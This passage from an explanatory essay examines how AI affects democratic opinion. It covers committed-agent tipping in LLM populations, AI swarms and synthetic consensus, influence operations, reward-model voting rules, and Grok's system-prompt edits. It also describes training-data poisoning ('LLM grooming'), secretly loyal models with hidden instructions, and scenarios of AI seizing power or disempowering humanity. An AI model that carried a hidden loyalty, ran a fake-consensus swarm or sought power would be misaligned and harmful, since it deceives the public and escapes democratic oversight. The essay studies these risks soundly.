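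De Marzo and colleagues produced this effect with Gemma. When they added 35 committed agents to 50 ordinary ones and later removed them, the group continued to favor biological sex classification. On energy, they added 225 committed agents to 50 ordinary ones, and the group still returned to renewables afterwards. Across all models, the observed tipping points were close to the predicted ones, and in some cases fewer than 10% committed agents were enough to tip the group.

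### Evidence from other AI populations

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had AI agents play a version of the naming game. In most of their trials, 24 agents met in random pairs, each chose a letter, and they scored points if the letters matched. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The groups agreed on one letter without central coordination, usually within 15 rounds. Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference between them.

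Committed agents could overturn a letter the group had settled on, but the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter they were trying to replace. Groups running on Llama 3.1 70B sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. A threshold measured for one model and one question therefore doesn't reliably predict the threshold for a different model or question.

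Barrie and Törnberg argued that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and repeated its known outcome. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that, when asked about the game, the models described it as one against a single partner. They added that an agent following a memorised script would have kept the established letter, yet committed minorities overturned it. This is a good answer to the claim that the models repeated a known outcome, but it doesn't rule out that they learned from training how to behave in games of this kind.

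*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, October 2026) reported that committed agents failed to win over simulated AI populations. Dhayalkar asked eight small models how confident they were in a claim, told them what one peer thought and recorded how they revised their answer. The 45 claims included facts, popular myths and open questions. Dhayalkar used 73,080 of these measurements to derive a formula for each model's revisions, then simulated populations of 10,000 agents. Each agent met one random neighbour per round for 30 rounds.

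Some agents were committed, meaning their confidence in the claim was fixed at 95%. Raising their share from zero to 10% moved the population's average confidence by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it often prevented agreement. For one Qwen model, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 91% to 17%, and for Llama it fell from 100% to zero.

Dhayalkar counted a run as consensus only if the standard deviation of the agents' confidence was below 0.12, which may explain part of this apparent fragmentation. Suppose 90% of the agents agree exactly on a confidence of 0.3 and the committed 10% stay at 0.95. If the measure includes the committed agents, the standard deviation is 0.195, so the run doesn't count as consensus even though only the committed agents disagree.

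The outcome depended mostly on the model. Many models became slightly more or less confident with each exchange, regardless of the evidence, and these small shifts added up. For four of the eight models, populations of agents came to believe false claims. The shape of the network explained almost none of the variation. In smaller tests with 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

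### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in how much an agent knows about the others and about its own past.

| Experiment | What an agent sees | What it knows of its past | Effect of committed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | The opinions of all the others | Nothing | They can tip the group permanently |
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | One partner's choice | Its last few meetings | They can tip the group, at 2% to 67% |
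| Dhayalkar | One peer's confidence | Its previous answer | They prevent agreement but don't win |

Dhayalkar may have used too few committed agents to reach a tipping point. They made up at most 10% of the population, well below the 25% in Centola's groups. That is about 11 committed agents for every 100 others, compared with 19 in the worked example. A test that stops at 10% can't rule out a tipping point at a higher share, but its result does conflict with the cases in which De Marzo and colleagues needed less than 10%.

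Agents that hear from one peer at a time also cannot see which side has a majority, so they cannot follow it. Flint Ashery's agents partly overcame this by remembering several meetings. If Dhayalkar's agents had simply copied each peer they met, the committed 10% would have won over about 96% of the others within 30 rounds. It won over far fewer, which suggests that the models' tendencies outweighed their peers' influence. De Marzo's agents, by contrast, had no access to their previous opinions and so had no reason to stick to them.

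The questions also differed, and a model's answer about a fact may be harder to change than its preference between two political labels. In De Marzo's rule, that is a larger bias, and a group with a large enough bias has only one stable state.

Time could also matter. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated simple agents that follow the local majority while committed agents move among them. In many versions of the model, the committed minority always won if the simulation ran long enough. A minority that appears to fail in a short experiment could therefore succeed in a longer one.

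The finding that networks hardly matter probably also depends on the study's design. Dhayalkar's agents heard from one neighbour per round whether they had three neighbours or 300, so the network had few ways to affect them. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, each of Baumann and Starnini's 1,000 agents saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and then decided whether to share it. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared it. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the same fraction, the probability rose to between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

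As a result, whether sharing spread depended on both the network and the post. On two of the three types of network Baumann and Starnini tested, a post reached half of the agents if between 6% and 21% shared it at the start. They could predict these results from the behaviour of single agents only if they had measured how each agent responded with its particular number of contacts. Their predictions failed when they used an agent's response in one large group, which is how De Marzo and colleagues measured their agents. The experiment can't show whether a population that has tipped would stay that way, because agents could never withdraw a post they had shared.

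Two other experiments support the view that agents' networks affect how their opinions develop. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had agents debate their neighbours and found that opinions converged more easily when agents had more contacts who disagreed with them. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents split into opposing camps when they chose their own contacts, but one camp came to dominate when the network was random or fixed.

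Together, the experiments show that committed minorities can tip some AI populations, but there is no single threshold. To predict what a particular group will do, researchers need to test the model it uses on the question at hand, with the information its agents will see.

### AI swarms and synthetic consensus

Opinion models treat committed agents as members of the population, but an operator could also create fake ones. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) about AI swarms, groups of AI-controlled accounts that pursue a shared goal. The accounts keep stable identities and remember past exchanges. They vary their tone, adapt to people's reactions and work across several platforms with little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts often posted identical messages on a schedule, which made them easier to detect.

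A swarm could create a synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree. Suppose 60 accounts in Mill Street's online groups oppose the closure. They appear to belong to people such as a nurse, a cyclist and a grandfather who worries about his bus, and they sometimes argue about parking. A resident who reads their posts may conclude that people with little in common have reached the same view separately. If one operator runs all 60 accounts, their agreement is evidence of only one person's opinion, even if every message is true.

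De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the balance of opinion they see, which may differ from the real one. An operator can therefore make up for a lack of accounts by posting more. In the worked example with a tipping point of 19, four committed accounts, each posting five times as often as everyone else, fill as much of the conversation as 20 ordinary accounts. If a platform's ranking software also promotes their posts, the operator needs even fewer accounts.

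Schroeder and colleagues say these harms are more likely where platforms reward coordinated posting, and less likely if people become more sceptical or turn to news outlets they trust. Exposing a swarm doesn't necessarily undo the damage. Some operators may even want people to find out, because residents who learn that 60 of their neighbours were fake may start to doubt the real ones.

### Influence operations and their reach

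The best-measured influence operation is the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter during the 2016 US election. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the agency's content, so its many posts did not give it a large audience. The researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, though the agency may also have wanted to spread distrust, which the research would not necessarily have captured.

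Researchers can also follow individual voters over several years. *Who is falling for foreign influence?* (Grinberg, 2026) examined how 664,744 registered US voters on Twitter interacted with covert state accounts between 2017 and 2021. Such a panel can show who encounters an operation, but the data end before ChatGPT's launch, so they can't show how far an AI swarm would reach.

Operators now use AI routinely. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two campaigns that used invented journalists and a think tank to spread geopolitical messages. The Russian one, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", had a supposed research platform. The Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines", planted articles and posted comments in bulk. Both produced internal reports, which suggests that people were supervising the work. A swarm in Schroeder's sense would need far less supervision.

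A propaganda campaign may not aim to make people believe its stories. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), by Jackson and Hendrix, introduces a Clemson University study that followed false stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. The stories came from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. Someone who searches for a rumour may reject it, but the campaign has still changed what that person is thinking about. It has influenced the agenda, one of the four stages of a collective decision, without necessarily changing any opinion. Jackson and Hendrix also mention that X took down a network of 200,000 accounts. The size of the network indicates how cheaply someone can create accounts, but it doesn't measure how many people paid attention to them.

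Chatbots can spread such stories to more people. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from the Russia-linked video. A voter who distrusts an anonymous account might believe the same claim from a chatbot. This creates a feedback loop if people then post the chatbot's answer as confirmation.

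None of these cases shows that an AI-run operation changed an election. The record so far gives good evidence of attempts but much weaker evidence of effects. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is unclear whether they influence public opinion. The warning about swarms is based on what AI agents can already do and on models of how groups respond.

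### AI answers in opinion surveys

Synthetic opinions can also enter the surveys that politicians use to learn what the public wants. Suppose an online poll asks 1,000 residents about Mill Street, and 520 want it open while 480 want it closed. An operator could reverse the result by adding 41 fake respondents who favour closure. Persuading 21 real people to switch sides would also reverse it, but would take much more work.

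Contamination doesn't require a plot. People who answer surveys for small payments can save time by letting a chatbot fill them in. If 10% of respondents do this and the chatbot chooses closure 80% of the time, while real support is 48%, the poll reports

0.9 × 48% + 0.1 × 80% = 51.2%

A larger sample would not remove this shared error of 3.2 points, but its smaller margin of error would make the result look more reliable. Having respondents use different chatbots might not help either. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models leaned in similar directions across the study's opinion pairs, so the models' answers would often shift a poll the same way.

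A wrong poll can then change the opinion it was supposed to measure. If residents conform strongly, some will move towards the reported majority, and the next poll will show more real support for closure. Even if they conform weakly and the false lead has little effect on what they think, the council may still act on it, since councillors often have no better measure of public opinion. Pollsters can reduce the risk by recruiting people from an address list and interviewing some in person, but each answer then costs much more.

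### From AI populations to human publics

Experiments with AI populations show that tipping is possible, but most of the differences between people and these agents make people harder to tip. De Marzo's agents read a list of labels and chose one, with nothing to lose by changing sides and no past opinion to defend. A Mill Street shopkeeper who has spoken against the closure at two meetings would have to explain a change of mind to her customers.

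Party, religion and occupation act like a strong bias in De Marzo's rule. With β = 2, a group whose bias exceeds 0.27 returns to its preferred opinion once the pressure ends. On an issue such as abortion, many voters probably have a bias well above that. As with one-to-one persuasion, a swarm would have a better chance of changing opinion on an unfamiliar question, such as a street closure.

People also talk to friends whom they know to be real. In the worked example with no bias, the group tips when committed agents supply about 16% of what each member hears. Suppose half of what residents hear about Mill Street comes from online groups and the rest from conversations that reflect what the town really thinks. The operator then needs about 47 fake accounts for every 100 real ones, instead of 19. If less than 16% of what residents hear comes from online groups, no number of fake accounts can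 tip the town. This calculation treats every voice as equally influential, though most people would probably trust a friend more than an unknown account.

People also seem to conform differently from AI agents. Baumann and Starnini found that the more contacts an agent had, the smaller the fraction of them that had to share a post before the agent shared it too. They cite studies of people with different results. Among Skype users, the fraction needed did not seem to depend on the number of contacts, and on Twitter, highly connected users were less likely to share any particular message because so many messages competed for their attention. A simulation that uses AI agents in place of citizens could therefore predict a cascade that real people would not produce.

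Centola's experiment involved real people, so it is better evidence about the public, but its participants earned money by agreeing and had no stake in which name won. Voters often care a lot about which side wins, and a secret ballot prevents anyone from rewarding them for matching their neighbours. When Centola and colleagues extended their model to people who favour the established convention, a committed minority could still succeed, but it had to be slightly larger.

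A swarm may therefore change what people say more easily than how they vote. A resident who believes everyone opposes the closure may stop defending it in public and still vote for it. But her silence makes the opposition look larger to other residents, and a council that listens only to the public debate could drop the closure before anyone votes.

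## How politics shapes the AI

People with political aims can influence AI systems. Developers write a model's rules and choose the feedback that trains it. Owners change its instructions, governments set conditions for selling or running it, and outsiders plant text for it to learn from. When a resident asks a chatbot about Mill Street, all of these groups may have influenced the answer.

### Rules and training feedback

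After its first training, on a vast body of text, a language model can answer a political question in many plausible ways. Developers then train it to prefer some answers to others. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares this problem to that of a judge when several rules could fit a case. Values have to settle the choice, and people disagree about whose values to use.

One training method uses a written list of principles, known as a constitution. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, then compares pairs of answers to produce more training data. Anthropic, which developed the method, drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights for Claude's constitution. Choosing principles is political even if nobody means to favour a party, because people disagree about questions such as how far to limit free speech to protect people from abuse.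 Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the researchers who introduced the method chose their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

Another common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual procedure treats disagreement between raters as noise around one correct judgement. That may be reasonable for a question about grammar, but people who disagree about closing Mill Street often want different things.

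Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who train a model on many people's judgements are making a collective decision. Someone chooses which people to ask, what standard they should apply and how to combine their answers. Developers have often recruited raters through online job platforms, so the judgements come from whoever takes the work. They could instead select raters the way organisers of citizens' assemblies select members, so that the raters represent the whole population.

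### Three raters and a cycle

Suppose three raters compare three answers to the question of what the city should do with Mill Street.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Close it | Close it at weekends | Keep it open |
| Ben | Close it at weekends | Keep it open | Close it |
| Carla | Keep it open | Close it | Close it at weekends |

Carla puts the weekend plan last because she thinks changing rules would confuse drivers. Two of the three raters prefer a closed street over the weekend plan, two prefer the weekend plan over an open street, and two prefer an open street over a closed one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever answer the AI gives, two of the three raters prefer a different one.

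A reward model cannot reproduce this cycle, because it gives each answer a single number. If the raters compare all three pairs equally often, the three answers get the same score. But suppose the developer never asks anyone to compare closing the street with keeping it open. In each of the other two comparisons, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the winner. The standard formula multiplies these odds, which gives odds of 4 to 1 that a rater prefers closing the street to keeping it open. The reward model therefore predicts that 80% of raters prefer closure, when only a third do, and closure gets the highest score. Leaving out a different pair would make a different answer win, so whoever selects the comparisons can determine the result without changing any rater's opinion.

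Adding more raters doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one voter dictates the result. A developer therefore has to decide which condition to give up.

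### The voting rule inside the training

Most developers use a training method that contains a voting rule, though they don't announce it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under ideal conditions the standard reward model ranks answers as a Borda count would. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. This rule favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, and critics have long complained that it rewards blandness.

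It is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models produce in abundance. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer an answer that recommends closing Mill Street, and 45 prefer one that recommends keeping it open. Closure wins. The developer then adds a clumsier paraphrase of the second answer, which everyone ranks just below the original:

closure = 55 × 2 = 110 points

open street = 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145 points

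The open street now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In this example, that would put closure first again, because it wins both of its comparisons. This step changes the voting rule and, here, the AI's political advice, though an engineer might regard it as cleaning the data.

Raters can also exaggerate. If three people honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, the average is 5. The first rater can pull it down to 4 by giving a 0. Using the middle rating instead of the average would remove the incentive to exaggerate, since the middle rating would be 6 either way.

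### Grok and its owner

An owner can change a finished model's politics within minutes by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Elon Musk's company xAI blamed such an edit for the "white genocide" remarks that its chatbot Grok made on the social network X in May 2025. It said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its normal review, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025), but it didn't disclose who had made the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI promised safeguards, including published prompts, a review of every change and round-the-clock monitoring.

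In an earlier case, in February, an update briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The company blamed an employee for that change too.

Internal review can stop a rogue employee but offers little protection against changes the owner wants. When Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

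The New York Times measured the broader shift by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different prompts that xAI had used. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. This suggests that the slant came partly from the prompt, not only from the underlying training.

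Prompts are an easy but imprecise way to steer a model. In early July 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them, and to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company removed the first instruction on 8 July, but a week later it restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, told NPR (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. An owner who wanted a subtler slant would probably have to retrain the model, and that change wouldn't show in a published prompt.

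### Governments as customers and regulators

A government can influence AI models by refusing to buy those it considers biased. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

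The order doesn't regulate models sold to the public, but federal terms could still affect the answers ordinary users get, because training one model for everyone is cheaper than training a separate one for the government.

In practice, the order mostly requires disclosure. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to ask vendors for their usage policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also request system prompts, the results of bias tests and details of any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) added the principles to its policy that May. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. *In Bid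 to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the guidance doesn't ban any particular model.

A vendor could therefore keep a political slant by disclosing it. The greater pressure on vendors may come from the order's vagueness. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma but gives no test for recognising others. A company that cannot tell what officials will consider biased has a reason to avoid anything they might dislike. In August 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations asked the government to remove the "unbiased AI" requirements from its draft contract terms because they were ill-defined.

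China regulates the content of AI answers directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Under a technical standard from 2024, providers test whether their model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The 5% limit discourages providers from making models that refuse every question about politics.

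A provider can comply by training the model to refuse or by adding a separate filter that blocks its answers. Someone who downloads the model and runs it in another country gets the effects of the training but not the filter.

### Text planted for machines

People with no access to a model can still try to influence it by publishing text that developers will collect for training. Schroeder and colleagues call this "LLM grooming" and cite the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of web domains that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. This suggests that the articles are meant to be collected by the programs that gather text for language models. A false story in a model's training data could then reappear in its answers without any link to the original site.

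The network's design is evidence of what its operators want, but not of how well the method works. Developers remove duplicates and filter out unreliable sites, and everything else written on a subject dilutes a few thousand planted articles. The method should therefore work best on subjects with little other coverage. A hundred fake reports that a trial closure of Mill Street ruined its shops might be most of a model's training data about the street, but the same number about the Second World War would be a tiny fraction of the data on the war.

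A chatbot may also repeat a planted story that it found in a web search while answering. Researchers can tell whether the story came from search or from training by asking the same question with search turned off. This matters because a company can block a website from its search tool in minutes but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned.

### Learning from opinions the AI has influenced

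An AI can also change the opinions its next version learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank whose model predicts that a customer will default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If she defaults, her case enters the data for the bank's next model and seems to confirm the first model's prediction.

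A simple calculation shows when such a loop matters. Suppose a chatbot leans a few points towards keeping Mill Street open, its users move a little in that direction, and the developer trains the next version partly on their feedback. Then

new lean = *s* + *k* × old lean

Here *s* is the lean that comes from sources the chatbot hasn't influenced, and *k* is the strength of the feedback:

*k* = share of feedback from the chatbot's users × points they move per point of lean × amplification in training

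Training can amplify the effect because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, it can turn a small difference in two answers' scores into a large difference in how often the model gives them. If half the feedback comes from users, users move 0.1 points per point of lean, and training doubles the effect, then *k* is 0.1. If 80% of the feedback comes from users, users move half a point per point of lean, and training triples the effect, then *k* is 1.2. The table starts with a bias of 4 points.

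| Feedback *k* | Bias after 1 retraining | After 5 | After 10 | Final lean if outside sources add 1 point each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Keeps growing |
| 1.2 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 24.8 | Keeps growing |

The middle three columns assume that *s* is zero, so a bias dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1, until hardly anyone is left to persuade. The last column shows that a loop can do harm even if it settles. With *k* at 0.8, a persistent outside lean of 1 point becomes a lean of 5, because the final value is *s* ÷ (1 − *k*). Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example has the same form.

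These values of *k* are invented. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely moved people's views in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, so *k* may be far below 1 for an ordinary assistant.

Feedback can also make a prediction wrong. If a traffic app predicts a jam on Mill Street, drivers avoid it and the street is clear. The next version predicts a clear street, so the drivers return and cause a jam. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between two answers forever. They prove that retraining settles on one model if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. A later review with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a related result that retraining on text written by earlier models settles if the share of such text is small enough.

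*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that even when feedback is strong, a weak outside signal can determine where retraining leads, provided that the training method keeps the model's predictions from growing without limit. This happens because the outside signal points the same way every time, while the feedback only returns what the model already predicted. For a chatbot, this signal could come from injury records or from surveys of people who don't use it.

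### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this kind of loop could entrench false beliefs. In their model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making imperfect measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. But the AI's answer already includes their own belief, so they count it twice. They then report a more confident belief, which the AI passes on to everyone.

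The outcome depends on how much the AI trusts each person (λ₁) and how much each person trusts the AI (λ₂), where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With *N* − 1 people and one AI, the group is certain to miss the truth in the long run if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below that threshold, the group is certain to find the truth. With 100 people, the threshold is reached when both kinds of trust are only 0.1. Lock-in is harder with a million users, because the AI would normally give each of them very little weight. If it weights them equally and the weights add up to 1, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem also doesn't cover how far the group ends up from the truth. A group that settles on a 29% fall in injuries when the true figure is 30% counts as locked in to a false belief, even though the error is harmless.

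Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 AI agents that held opinions on four political and social topics and repeatedly consulted an AI authority, whose views came from the agents. On every topic, the agents' opinions ended up close together near one extreme. However, the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and the agents never received new evidence about the topics.

To look for the effect in real life, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three version changes that had enough data. A separate analysis that followed the most active 1% of users found a decline on all six measures, but only two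 of the declines were statistically significant.

Over the longer term, variety in these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues don't know why the drops occurred, and a new version might have attracted different uses. The data also show only what people wrote to a chatbot, not what they believed. A developer could test the hypothesis better by keeping some randomly chosen users on an older version for longer and surveying both groups on topics they hadn't discussed with the chatbot.

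### Measuring slant

Researchers can measure a model's political slant by giving it matching requests from opposite sides, such as essays for and against a tax cut, and comparing the answers. Anthropic published results from such a test in November 2025. The test rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. A Claude model did the grading, so it could have missed any slant it shared with the models it graded.

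OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so that figure would be small even if a noticeable share of the political answers were biased.

People's own judgements are less favourable. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models, all since replaced by newer ones, to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Perceived slant fell when the researchers told the models to be neutral. But respondents may call an answer slanted because it contradicts a false belief they hold, so their ratings can't settle whether the answer is fair.

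### What neutrality could mean

Grok's answers about political violence illustrate the dispute over what models should aim for. On 16 May 2025, it declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". In June, it said that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies supported. After the July changes, it associated the left with more violent incidents.

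Someone who defines neutrality as following the evidence would want the answer that the best research supports, along with a warning that deaths and incidents are different measures. Someone who defines it as equal treatment might want the same criticism of both sides, or of neither. The two definitions conflict whenever the facts favour one side. Suppose that 20 of every 100 claims by one party are false, compared with 10 of every 100 by its rival. An accurate chatbot would correct the first party twice as often, so it would fail a bias test that counted corrections. The US order requires both truth and neutrality but doesn't explain what to do in such a case.

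Equal treatment is also harder to define where there are more than two parties. A Dutch chatbot could give every party the same space or allocate space by vote share, but large parties would object to the first rule and small parties would object just as strongly to the second.

A chatbot can help one political side by refusing to answer, even if it never openly takes sides. If it won't discuss corruption, corrupt politicians benefit most. Its refusals can also be uneven, as when it criticises one candidate but declines to criticise the other.

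A developer could combine these approaches by having the AI follow the evidence on facts, present several sides on values and decline to tell people how to vote. In the Mill Street case, a chatbot would report the expected fall in injuries, set out the arguments about longer drives and leave the choice to the resident. It would still have to decide which questions are factual, since the shopkeepers think it is a fact that the closure would ruin them and the parents think it is a guess.

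## Whether democratic control could be lost by lawful steps

When a ministry relies on a slanted or faulty AI, voters can normally elect a government that will replace the AI. Democratic control is lost when citizens can no longer correct or remove those who rule, even if elections continue. In theory, this could happen without a coup or a rigged vote count, through contracts, laws and budgets that parliament approved.

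*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which depends on a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. For an electorate, sensing means finding out what the government has done, deciding means choosing between real alternatives, and intervening means that a new government can change course. A break anywhere in the loop is enough to lose control. For example, citizens can vote out a government without regaining control if the new one can't switch off the AI systems left behind.

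Inequality alone doesn't meet this definition. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that countries with free and fair elections can have great inequalities of power, wealth and influence, and concludes that democracy cannot hold powerful AI to account. That conclusion, which implies that citizens have little control left to lose, goes too far. Voters still sometimes defeat wealthy interests, as they did in the 2026 local ballot measures on data centres. A better test is whether a majority that wants a change, and keeps voting for it, eventually gets it. The result may differ by issue, so a country could fail the test on AI policy but pass it on schools.

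### Three versions

Democratic control could be lost if an AI with aims of its own gained power. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dung reasons that developers could build a system capable of this by then, that competition will lead someone to build it, and that giving such a system the right aims is a hard technical problem. This conclusion also depends on the AI seeking power. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that resources and influence could help an AI reach other goals, but they add that it doesn't follow that every capable AI will seek resources and influence.

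A small group could instead gain power through AI that obeys it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-enabled coups*. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Tom Davidson, describes three routes:

- **Singular loyalty:** for example, a president buys military systems that obey only the president.
- **Secret loyalty:** for example, a company's chief executive hides instructions in a model that the government later buys.
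- **Exclusive access:** one group has AI far stronger than anyone else's.

These routes can end in an illegal seizure of power, but they may begin lawfully. For example, a president usually has the legal right to choose a supplier.

The remaining version is gradual disempowerment, in which everyone slowly loses control of institutions. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that the economy, culture and the state could each stop serving human preferences because of the incentives they face. This can happen without anyone wanting it and without any AI gaining the control that humans lose.

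A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who seizes power with AI would make it easy for the AI to take that power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the system when few humans were available to check it.

### The argument they share

All three versions depend on roughly the same argument:

1. Advanced AI gives whoever directs it a large advantage in advice, persuasion and organisation.
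2. Lawful channels, such as elections, contracts and appointments, turn that advantage into power.
3. Rulers come to need citizens less as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
4. By the time citizens try to correct the situation, they no longer can.

### How large the advantage would be

The best data are on persuasion. AI out-persuaded elite debaters in text conversations, although most of its effect later faded. The evidence on political advice and organisation is much thinner. Davidson told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that within a few years AI might surpass the best humans in the skills needed to gain power. That is a forecast, but part of the advantage is already clear. A party can run 500 copies of an AI agent if it pays for the computing, whereas it would have to find and keep 500 experienced organisers, some of whom would leave if they disliked its plans.

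A governing party's rivals can buy AI too, which would cancel out much of its advantage. If the governing party's AI would raise its lead by 4 points and the opposition's AI would cut it by 3, the net gain is 1 point. That gain would probably shrink further if both parties used the same model. The gap between the two sides' AI therefore matters more than the strength of the best model. A government could widen the gap by reserving the strongest systems for itself, but this is harder to maintain because a model is much easier to run than to train. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a single small cluster can run it. Anyone who obtains a copy can therefore use it without the chips needed to train it.

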